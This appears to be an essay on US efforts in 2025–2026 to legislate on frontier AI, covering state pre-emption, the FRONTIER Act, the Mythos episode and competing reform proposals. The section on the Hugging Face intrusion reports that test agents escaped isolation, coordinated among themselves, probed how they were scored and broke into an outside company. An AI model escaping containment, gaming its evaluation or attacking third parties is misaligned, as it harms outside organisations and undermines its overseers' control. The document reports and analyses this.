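The administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission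 proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied each time that neither the president nor an agency could override state law in this way.

No court had settled that question by the end of November, but a threat can sway legislators without a ruling. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier-model bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Republican voters still chose Fiefia over a sitting state senator in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

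### The government's response to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave some companies early access. Several of these companies warned the government that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), some officials then proposed strict licensing before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe first, as drug companies do. People close to Silicon Valley objected.

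Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It told agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

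The president could do all this without winning a vote. His officials also had better information than most legislators, because the companies testing Mythos had gone to them directly. They could restrict the models before arguing about their legal authority, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe as contested. To pass a statute, Congress would have had to decide who held that power, what evidence they needed, how long a ban could last and how a company could appeal, and each of these questions gives some member a reason to object.

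The administration had no such rules to follow, and it went from a voluntary scheme to a ban and back within a month. A developer could not have predicted in May what the government would allow in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn that a company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model may hesitate to tell a government that might shut the model down. Legislation could reduce this risk by requiring companies to disclose such findings and limiting what officials may do with the information.

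The Mythos episode supports Lippmann's view that insiders usually act before the public notices a problem, since the June order and the ban did not require rousing the electorate. It also fits Kingdon's model better than a theory in which only disasters produce action, because the government responded to what an AI model could do before anyone had used it to do serious damage. But the episode produced only an order and a temporary ban, and a later president would not have to keep either.

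### The FRONTIER Act

Congress's main response in June was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published for comment on 4 June. It would have required audits and safety frameworks from large developers and, for three years, overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year override.

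The sponsors took out the part on frontier models, narrowed its effect on state law and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
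- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- One with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether it had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

Counting spending as well as revenue would cover some companies that the state laws treat as small. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years would be at the second level, though its revenue would be well below California's $500 million threshold. The penalties are also heavier. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The theft of a model would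 count as an incident even if nobody had yet been hurt.

The outside assessment goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a company has kept its promises. It is also harder to do. The bill defines risk reduction as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause $1 trillion in damage. If the assessor compares expected values, the model passes when the chance of disaster is below

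50/1,000 = 5%

One expert might put that chance at 2% and another at 10%, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

If the outside body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The bill would therefore give the government a firm legal power to do what it had done in June, while making it harder to do so arbitrarily.

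The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: reports on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this restriction. The narrower wording won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the wording and complained that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations (*Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*).

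### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined in. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

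Like a focusing event, the intrusion was sudden and unusual, and it revealed a danger that could be much worse next time. But the victim was a technology company, nobody was injured, and there were no pictures of wreckage. The public also learned the details in stages, hearing first about an attack, then who was behind it, and only on 26 August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports, how many agents had taken part. In Birkland's theory, much of a disaster's political effect comes from surprise, but here the company knew more than everyone else for weeks.

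Members of Congress introduced a bill within days of the attack, but most of its text had been public since June, so the attack can't have prompted it. The attack did give the bill's sponsors an argument. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and seven weeks later neither had acted on it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

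On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Their letter, described in Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Congress could therefore no longer explain inaction, as it could in 2023, by having no bills ready to pass. The one AI-related bill the House passed that day, by 417 votes to 3, dealt with electricity. It would have directed state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats later blocked it on a 57–43 vote, three short of the 60 needed, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports.

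### OpenAI, the president and the voluntary accord

A week earlier, OpenAI had called for compulsory national safety rules based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns" (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and a requirement that developers notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. At the same time, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

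The company wanted the rules to apply only to a handful of rich laboratories, and preferred a federal system of independent assessments to separate state ones. Even so, a jump in AI capabilities had led one of the companies that a law would bind to change its public position and call for rules. That makes it harder to say that the whole industry was holding Congress back.

President Trump called the danger a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. Thune, by now the Senate majority leader, wasn't sure his own bill with Klobuchar would gain support. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

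Some senators still tried. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems, a request that any one senator could block. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy may have been right, but predictions like his also make a bill less likely to pass, because few senators will use scarce floor time on one that everyone expects to fail.

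On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and the accord left room for later regulation. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores an auditor breaks no law (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). If the thermostat model is right, the signing may still have reduced the demand for legislation, but nobody has measured whether it did.

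### After the elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From 3 January 2027 they will control the committees and the calendar in both chambers, and will be able to force witnesses to testify. But they will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and if Trump vetoes one, they will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

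Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision replaces the clause on state law with what she calls floor pre-emption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. For example, if the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, a federal ceiling would override New York's deadline, while a floor would override only state deadlines longer than 15 days. A floor is harder to apply when a state is stricter in one respect and laxer in another, for example if it demands more frequent audits by less independent auditors, because someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

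Federal attempts to override state AI laws have become narrower over time:

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Most unenforceable for ten years | Senate deleted it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Annual defence bill | Federal override | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | No court ruling on its limits |
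| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Laws on developing models overridden for three years | Sponsors narrowed it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties in three areas | In committee |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only weaker laws give way | Summary published, text to follow |

The new version would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may have to proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. He and other House Republicans hoped to pass a version of their summer bill before the Democrats took over, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a rival bill on 10 November that would require government testing before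 release. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes more than a dozen further proposals, including one from Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law and had just won a seat in the House.

Democrats also disagreed about who should handle them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on 1 December to Schumer, who had not said what he thought of the idea. Baumgartner and Jones argue that policy often changes after a subject moves to a new venue, which gives existing chairs a good reason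 to prevent the move. A new committee wouldn't necessarily make Congress act faster, though, since it would first need staff and defined powers.

Restrictions on selling AI chips to China had better prospects. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the company's board. Members of both parties then pressed to put export controls into the annual defence bill. They could draw on at least four existing bills, and both Johnson and Jeffries were in favour. At the start of December the controls had been proposed for the final text but not yet agreed.

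Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, the scandal involved a foreign rival, needed no technical explanation, and came when a bill was about to pass anyway. As with Sputnik, though, fear of a rival's progress motivated legislators. Export controls would not make American companies test their own models.

Congress was able to legislate in those weeks. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 to give final approval to a bill of nearly 500 pages that would speed up permits for energy projects and limit lawsuits against them (HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026)). Its sponsors had introduced it only in September. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, had urged Democrats to hold out for a better bill once they had the majority, but 46 of them voted for this one. Trump had promised to sign it.

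AP reported that by 4 December legislators had no clear consensus on the main ideas for an AI safety law, on whether it should override state laws, or on whether the Senate needed a new committee.

### Why no broad law passed

The low priority voters gave to frontier AI is a more plausible explanation for Congress's inaction in 2026 than slow public opinion. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey early that year, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The House almost unanimously passed a bill on electricity costs from data centres, an issue many voters cared about, but did not vote on the frontier-model bill. The electricity bill then failed in the Senate, so stronger public feeling would not have guaranteed a law.

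Money from AI companies probably had some effect, but it is hard to isolate, partly because a member who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record. Casar told Politico that Democrats "absolutely cannot let the AI money silence us", which suggests that some of his colleagues were worried about it (Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*). However, OpenAI asked Congress for a law in September and did not get one. The industry was also divided. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wanted a single national rulebook and estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About 94% of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which CCIA assumed rather than measured.

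The dispute over state laws did more visible damage, because it divided people who agreed on most of the safety rules. Suppose Republicans will accept a federal safety law only if it replaces at least half of the state rules on frontier models, and Democrats will accept one only if it replaces no more than a third. No bill can satisfy both, even if they agree on every audit and deadline. Support for the actual bill shifted in a similar way when the clause on state laws changed. Narrowing the clause in July gained the support of Public Knowledge, and turning it into a floor in November put Obernolte's support in doubt. But the dispute doesn't explain why the leaders never held a vote on the narrower bills, such as Kennedy's kill switch, that didn't depend on resolving it.

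Some Democrats were waiting for a better Congress. In July a senior aide asked Guggenheim "Why negotiate with yourselves" without knowing who would control the next one. In the earlier example, waiting was worth more than a compromise to any party with a better than even chance of winning. That assumed the winner could write the law. A party facing a hostile president can't, so let winning Congress be worth only 60 points instead of 80. Waiting is then worth

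60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p

which exceeds the 50 points from a compromise only if p is above 75%. With Trump as unpopular as he was, Democratic leaders may well have thought their chances were that good. But the Democrats who sponsored the FRONTIER Act didn't wait, and it was Republicans who decided in 2026 which bills got a vote.

The president's opposition therefore looks like the most important obstacle in September 2026. His party controlled both chambers, its leaders repeated his arguments, and he could have vetoed anything they passed. Congress did pass two laws he supported, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the permitting law. But two laws are little evidence, and his opposition can't have caused the failure of 2023 and 2024, when Biden was president and favoured safeguards. In those years Congress had no agreed bill, and each party controlled one chamber.

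The chip controls will be an early test of how much Trump's opposition matters, because his administration had approved sales that many members of both parties now want to prohibit. If Congress puts strict controls into the final defence bill against his wishes, his opposition will look less decisive than it did in September. The new Congress will be a second test, because Democrats will control the calendar and no longer have a reason to wait. If no frontier bill reaches the president's desk in 2027, the cause will probably be the Senate's 60-vote rule, the dispute over state laws or the Democrats' own committees.

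## Proposals for legislating ahead of public demand

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have plenty of draft AI bills to consider. Most voters favour regulating AI but rank it well below the cost of living. People who want Congress to act before a disaster disagree about what a legislature can usefully do that early. Some would wait for evidence of a particular danger, and others would prepare bills for the next crisis. A third group would build up the government's expertise first, and a fourth thinks AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary policymaking to keep up.

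### Waiting for evidence

One proposal is based on Collingridge's warning that an early law may aim at the wrong danger. Under this proposal, a legislature should first make companies disclose what they know, and impose restrictions only when the evidence shows what to restrict.

Amodei defends this sequence in his June 2026 essay. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it was unclear how to test for that or which precautions would work. The company therefore supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He also cites Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company committed to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the work (presumably a figure of speech), and some of the biggest risks weren't on the list.

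*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an earlier case of Congress making this kind of mistake. The Act regulated home taping, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete.

Amodei believes Claude Mythos Preview has now supplied the evidence. He wants independent bodies to test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. If AI later resembles nuclear material more than aircraft, he would accept stricter controls, but he doesn't want to legislate for that yet.

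Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside the essay that fills in many of the details. Together they imply the following steps:

| Step | What triggers it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and outside evaluation | Training above 10^25 operations, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | The thresholds apply automatically, and an agency reviews them every year |
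| Blocking further releases | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | The developer or its evaluator assesses the risk, and an agency or court acts on it |
| Stricter controls | AI that threatens humanity as a whole | Not specified |

Under the second row, the evaluator has a great deal of power. One safeguard Anthropic suggests would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and its evaluator both called a model safe and the government's scientists disagreed, the agency could do nothing unless it found fault with the evaluation itself. Companies might therefore look for lenient evaluators, so the framework also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. In a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, the evaluator can't block a release at all, according to the Institute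 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which adds that most of what the scheme needs has yet to be built.

Even a good evaluator may get an ambiguous result. Suppose 40 untrained people attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 12 succeed, while 6 out of 40 succeed without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The company could then release the model if the government had to prove it dangerous, but not if the company had to prove it safe. Legislators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof, because more evidence of this quality won't settle whether the model is dangerous.

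The main objection to waiting for evidence is that lawmaking is slow. If a law takes two years, legislators who start when the danger is clear will finish long after it has changed. Amodei himself worries that the government's early actions are at least a year behind the technology. It was also Amodei who decided that the evidence was now sufficient. Nobody had written down in 2024 what finding would justify moving from disclosure to compulsory tests, so a sceptic can always say that the evidence is still too weak. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the proposed rules would bind Anthropic and exempt most of its smaller competitors, so they don't look like an attempt to keep newcomers out.

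### Waiting for a shock

Some advocates doubt that Congress will pass a serious AI law without a crisis, so they propose drafting the law before a crisis comes. In *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*, Nam asks for "prepared legislation on the shelf" that legislators can pass as soon as they have the chance. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 are good precedents because Congress already had a bill when each disaster came.

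Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons to expect that AI will not provide such a convenient crisis. Safeguards may prevent the small harms that would otherwise serve as warnings, so the first serious misuse could come from a determined group and be very large. The danger may also grow by becoming more likely rather than by causing steadily worse accidents. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% in the first year and then doubles annually, to 2%, 4% and 8%. The chance of getting through all four years without one is

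0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.86

The yearly risk has grown eightfold, but most of the time there has been no disaster to prompt a law.

People might also fail to recognise an AI disaster as one. A cyberattack planned with AI can look like the work of a skilled gang, and investigators may need months to discover that AI was involved. Leicht points out that serious discussion of whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory began only years into the pandemic. By the time investigators traced an epidemic to an AI model, Congress might have used up its political will on hospitals and border controls.

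Finally, the first shock may concern a minor problem, and legislators may then feel they have dealt with AI. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany in the 1930s, which the German army went around in 1940. The TAKE IT DOWN Act partly fits his argument, since fake nude pictures led to a federal law while more dangerous abilities did not. But there is little sign that the act made Congress less willing to consider frontier models.

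The events of 2026 partly support Leicht's view of near-misses. He expected very few to make national headlines. The intrusion into Hugging Face did, but it had not led to a law by December.

A crisis that makes new policy possible can still lead to a bad decision. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies lack the expertise to judge a new model, the intelligence agencies or the military will probably take over. Both are used to secrecy and central control, so they may evaluate models without letting outsiders challenge the results. They may also prefer a ban, especially on open models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove.

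A hurried response can also come too late. The government can't recall an open model once a company has published it, or advanced chips once they have been sold abroad. Mythos was comparatively easy to deal with, because companies such as Mozilla could use a private version to find and repair flaws in their software within weeks. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to produce, even if a bill drafted in advance can save months after a biological attack.

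Nam's proposal partly avoids this problem, because he also wants the government to have the legal authority, before any crisis begins, to shut down a dangerous system. That requires a law now, so his proposal isn't really a case for waiting.

An opportunity to legislate may also come without a shock. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, correctly expected deadlock before the midterms and predicted a short window after the new Congress takes office. He thinks the window will close as candidates begin campaigning for the presidential primaries, probably in late 2027. He argues that legislators will want to show that they have done something, so they may trade a broad override of state laws for rules on incidental harms. He advises attaching good policy to issues that voters already care about, such as child safety and jobs, because negotiators can easily drop a separate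 section on frontier models.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, propose that governments prepare to regulate before deciding how. Their argument depends on four assumptions:

1. AI could, within ten years, change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks such AI will have, or how best to handle them.
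3. It will have military uses, so governments will have to oversee it to some extent.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to do this well.

If all four are true, waiting for certainty is a mistake, but so is guessing the right rules now. The best course is to keep as many options open as possible, which Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality". They would do this mainly by improving what the government knows and whom it employs:

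- Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information, such as test results, to a federal office. Independent auditors could later check both.
- The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law. Releasing a model like Mythos without warning would probably have been legal.
- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has about ten times the funding.
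- Agencies would pay more for specialists and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.
- The government would set security standards to help companies prevent the theft of their models.
- Congress would override state laws only after deciding on a federal approach, and only where the two conflict.

Few of these measures would slow AI development much, and most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. The proposal is radical in how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over, but this depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of reducing the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. Its expected value is

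0.05 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $5 billion

which is half its cost. If it would reduce the risk by ten points, it is worth $50 billion. The programme may well be a good investment, but the stakes alone can't justify any amount of spending.

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that collecting information and hiring scientists give the government little power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Their reply is fairly convincing for the measures they list.

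A bigger weakness is that preparation may replace action. An agency could collect reports for years while each new model seemed only slightly more dangerous than the last. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs, but don't say what the event should be. Writing such a rule requires some of the foresight they say governments lack. Even so, a rule would be better than leaving the decision entirely to whoever is in office when the danger appears.

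Their proposal is also the most politically realistic of the four, at least for new laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which analyzes state and foreign rules up to June 2026, likewise finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. These outcomes show what legislatures will accept, but they don't show whether the modest laws are enough.

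### Restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments have more time than the other proposals assume. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. An AI method can improve suddenly, but companies have to turn it into products, and workers and institutions have to learn to use them. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

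They argue that governments can therefore respond as problems appear. They oppose restrictions based on the assumption that AI will become uncontrollable, because these would concentrate the technology in a few companies and do more harm than good if the assumption is wrong. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, networks and other systems to withstand harm from any source. They do support some new laws, including transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, much as Winter and Bullock do, and want officials to be ready to change course. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

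The economy has so far behaved roughly as they expected. When they returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. The June ban on Mythos also bears out their fear that treating AI as an exceptional danger leads to arbitrary government power.

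Mythos is a harder case for Kapoor and Narayanan's view. An attacker can use a new tool without first reorganising a company, and they accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. They argue instead that defenders can use AI too. Defenders did so with Mythos, but they had time to repair their software because Anthropic had withheld the model from the public. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such restrictions can help for a few months, until open models catch up. The episode therefore gives some support to both resilience and a temporary power to delay a release.

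The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*, which holds that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them a route to the internet, and that ordinary security should have stopped them. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a harmful deployment can happen inside a laboratory before any customer has adopted the product.

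Critics also object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* points out that a technology's effects can be gradual at first even if it is unlike earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the charge that their worldview is almost a tautology and reply that they state it because others disagree. But if even electricity counts as normal, legislators can't use the label to decide how quickly to act.

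Resilience is also difficult to achieve in practice because it depends on many agencies and local bodies getting money and working together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is bad at this. They suspect that this is why presidents resort to emergency measures. Slow adoption may give Congress ten years, but the extra time will help little if Congress acts as it did from 2023 to 2026.

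### One capability jump under two statutes

Legislatures can write laws that adapt without a new vote. Under delegated rulemaking, the statute sets a goal and an agency writes and updates the details. A threshold can trigger duties when a model uses enough computing power or a test finds a dangerous ability. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Emergency powers let officials act first and justify the action afterwards.

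In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model in March 2028 that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Because the company used an efficient new method, training took only 4 × 10^25 operations. One country's rigid statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires only hacking tests. Another country's flexible statute requires basic screening of every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and imposes stricter duties if the screening finds a danger.

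| Time after the discovery | Rigid statute | Flexible statute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The company need not tell anyone | The company has reported the result |
| 10 days | The company may release the model | The agency suspends the release for up to 45 days |
| 55 days | Anyone can use the model | The suspension ends unless a court has extended it |
| 9 months | A committee holds a hearing | The agency finishes a rule requiring tests for biological risks |
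| 24 months | The legislature may pass an amendment | Companies have been following the new rule for 15 months |
| 5 years | The hacking tests still apply, however outdated | The testing rules expire unless the legislature renews them |

The dates are invented, but they show where each tool saves time and where it is limited. If capabilities double every four months, they grow nearly fivefold in the nine months the agency takes to write its rule. The suspension covers part of that period, but only if a court agrees to extend it.

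The threshold makes the first difference, because the rigid statute misses the model altogether. Anthropic acknowledged this risk when it endorsed California's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 line. A threshold based on cost has the same problem. SB 1047 would have set the line at $100 million, but within months DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. (That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was higher.)

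The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Lori Trahan's office, would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The computing threshold will usually need to come down as training becomes more efficient. The bill would not cover the imagined virus model, and the official could not lower the thresholds to include it. The bill deals better with changes in testing methods, because an outside assessor would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

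The Supreme Court has recently restricted how much Congress can delegate to agencies, so courts might strike down a statute that only told officials to "make AI safe." Congress has to name the risks and the remedies, and leave the agency to update the tests.

Emergency powers carry the most risk of abuse. Winter and Bullock decided not to recommend expanding them, citing the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. But if a statute provides no emergency power, a president may claim one anyway. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, argues that the president has no legal basis for requiring new models to be vetted and that only Congress can create one. A narrow statutory power with a time limit and a right of appeal is probably safer than an unlimited power or none.

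Frazier also wants sunset clauses and compulsory reviews, because vetting rules tend to stay focused on old threats. However, a law with a sunset clause lapses if legislators do nothing, so the 41 senators needed to block a new law could end an existing one by blocking its renewal. An expiry date doesn't guarantee serious reconsideration either. Congress put expiry dates on many of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A sensible compromise would be to let the detailed tests expire while keeping the duty to report incidents.

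### The right to act before voters ask

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them by putting their opinion ahead of it. By 1780 he had lost so much support in the city that he withdrew from the election. His career there supports the case for acting early, but also shows its condition, that voters can remove a representative whose judgment they dislike.

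The American political scientist V. O. Key gave a practical defence of legislating ahead of public demand in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). He argued that politicians have to anticipate "latent opinion", his term for what voters will think once they see the results of a policy. By this reasoning, voters in 2030 may punish a legislator for failing to prevent a disaster that few of them mentioned in 2027.

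The polls suggest that voters already support incident reporting, so a legislator who backs it differs from them only in caring about it more. The same polls provide much weaker support for a power to keep a particular product off the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a harder objection, which applies even if a large majority supports legislation. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that AI may soon escape human control. This is a strong argument against banning research but a weaker one against requiring testing before release, because a company that releases a dangerous model also imposes a controversial belief, that the model is safe enough, on people who never agreed to the risk.

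In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish ordinary measures from extraordinary ones. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, if it restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of government. The June ban on Mythos had all three features. A law that let an agency block releases would have the first two but not the third, since elected legislators would have debated and voted on it in public. A duty to report incidents that have already occurred has hardly any of these features.

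Repealing a law in Congress is as hard as passing one, so a mistaken AI law could last for years after most people had turned against it. This is the best democratic argument for expiry dates. Inaction can also be hard to correct, because a new Congress cannot recall an open model the way it can repeal a testing requirement.

Acting faster also reduces democratic input. An agency that skips the usual public comment period can respond sooner, but people lose their chance to object. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this tension but argue that an unprepared government would be even less democratic, because it might seize control of AI development in an emergency.

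Early laws are also more likely to reflect the views of the companies they regulate, since few other people are paying attention. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem and calls public concern "democratic accountability working as it should", but the company he runs has also written a detailed proposal for how the government should supervise it. Legislators could reduce this influence by publishing companies' suggested wording and paying for independent experts.

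Most voters will never be able to judge whether a virus test is any good, but they can ask the kind of procedural question Lippmann recommended. For an AI law, they could ask when it expires, who can challenge an order to block a model, and when the public will next have a say on the tests.
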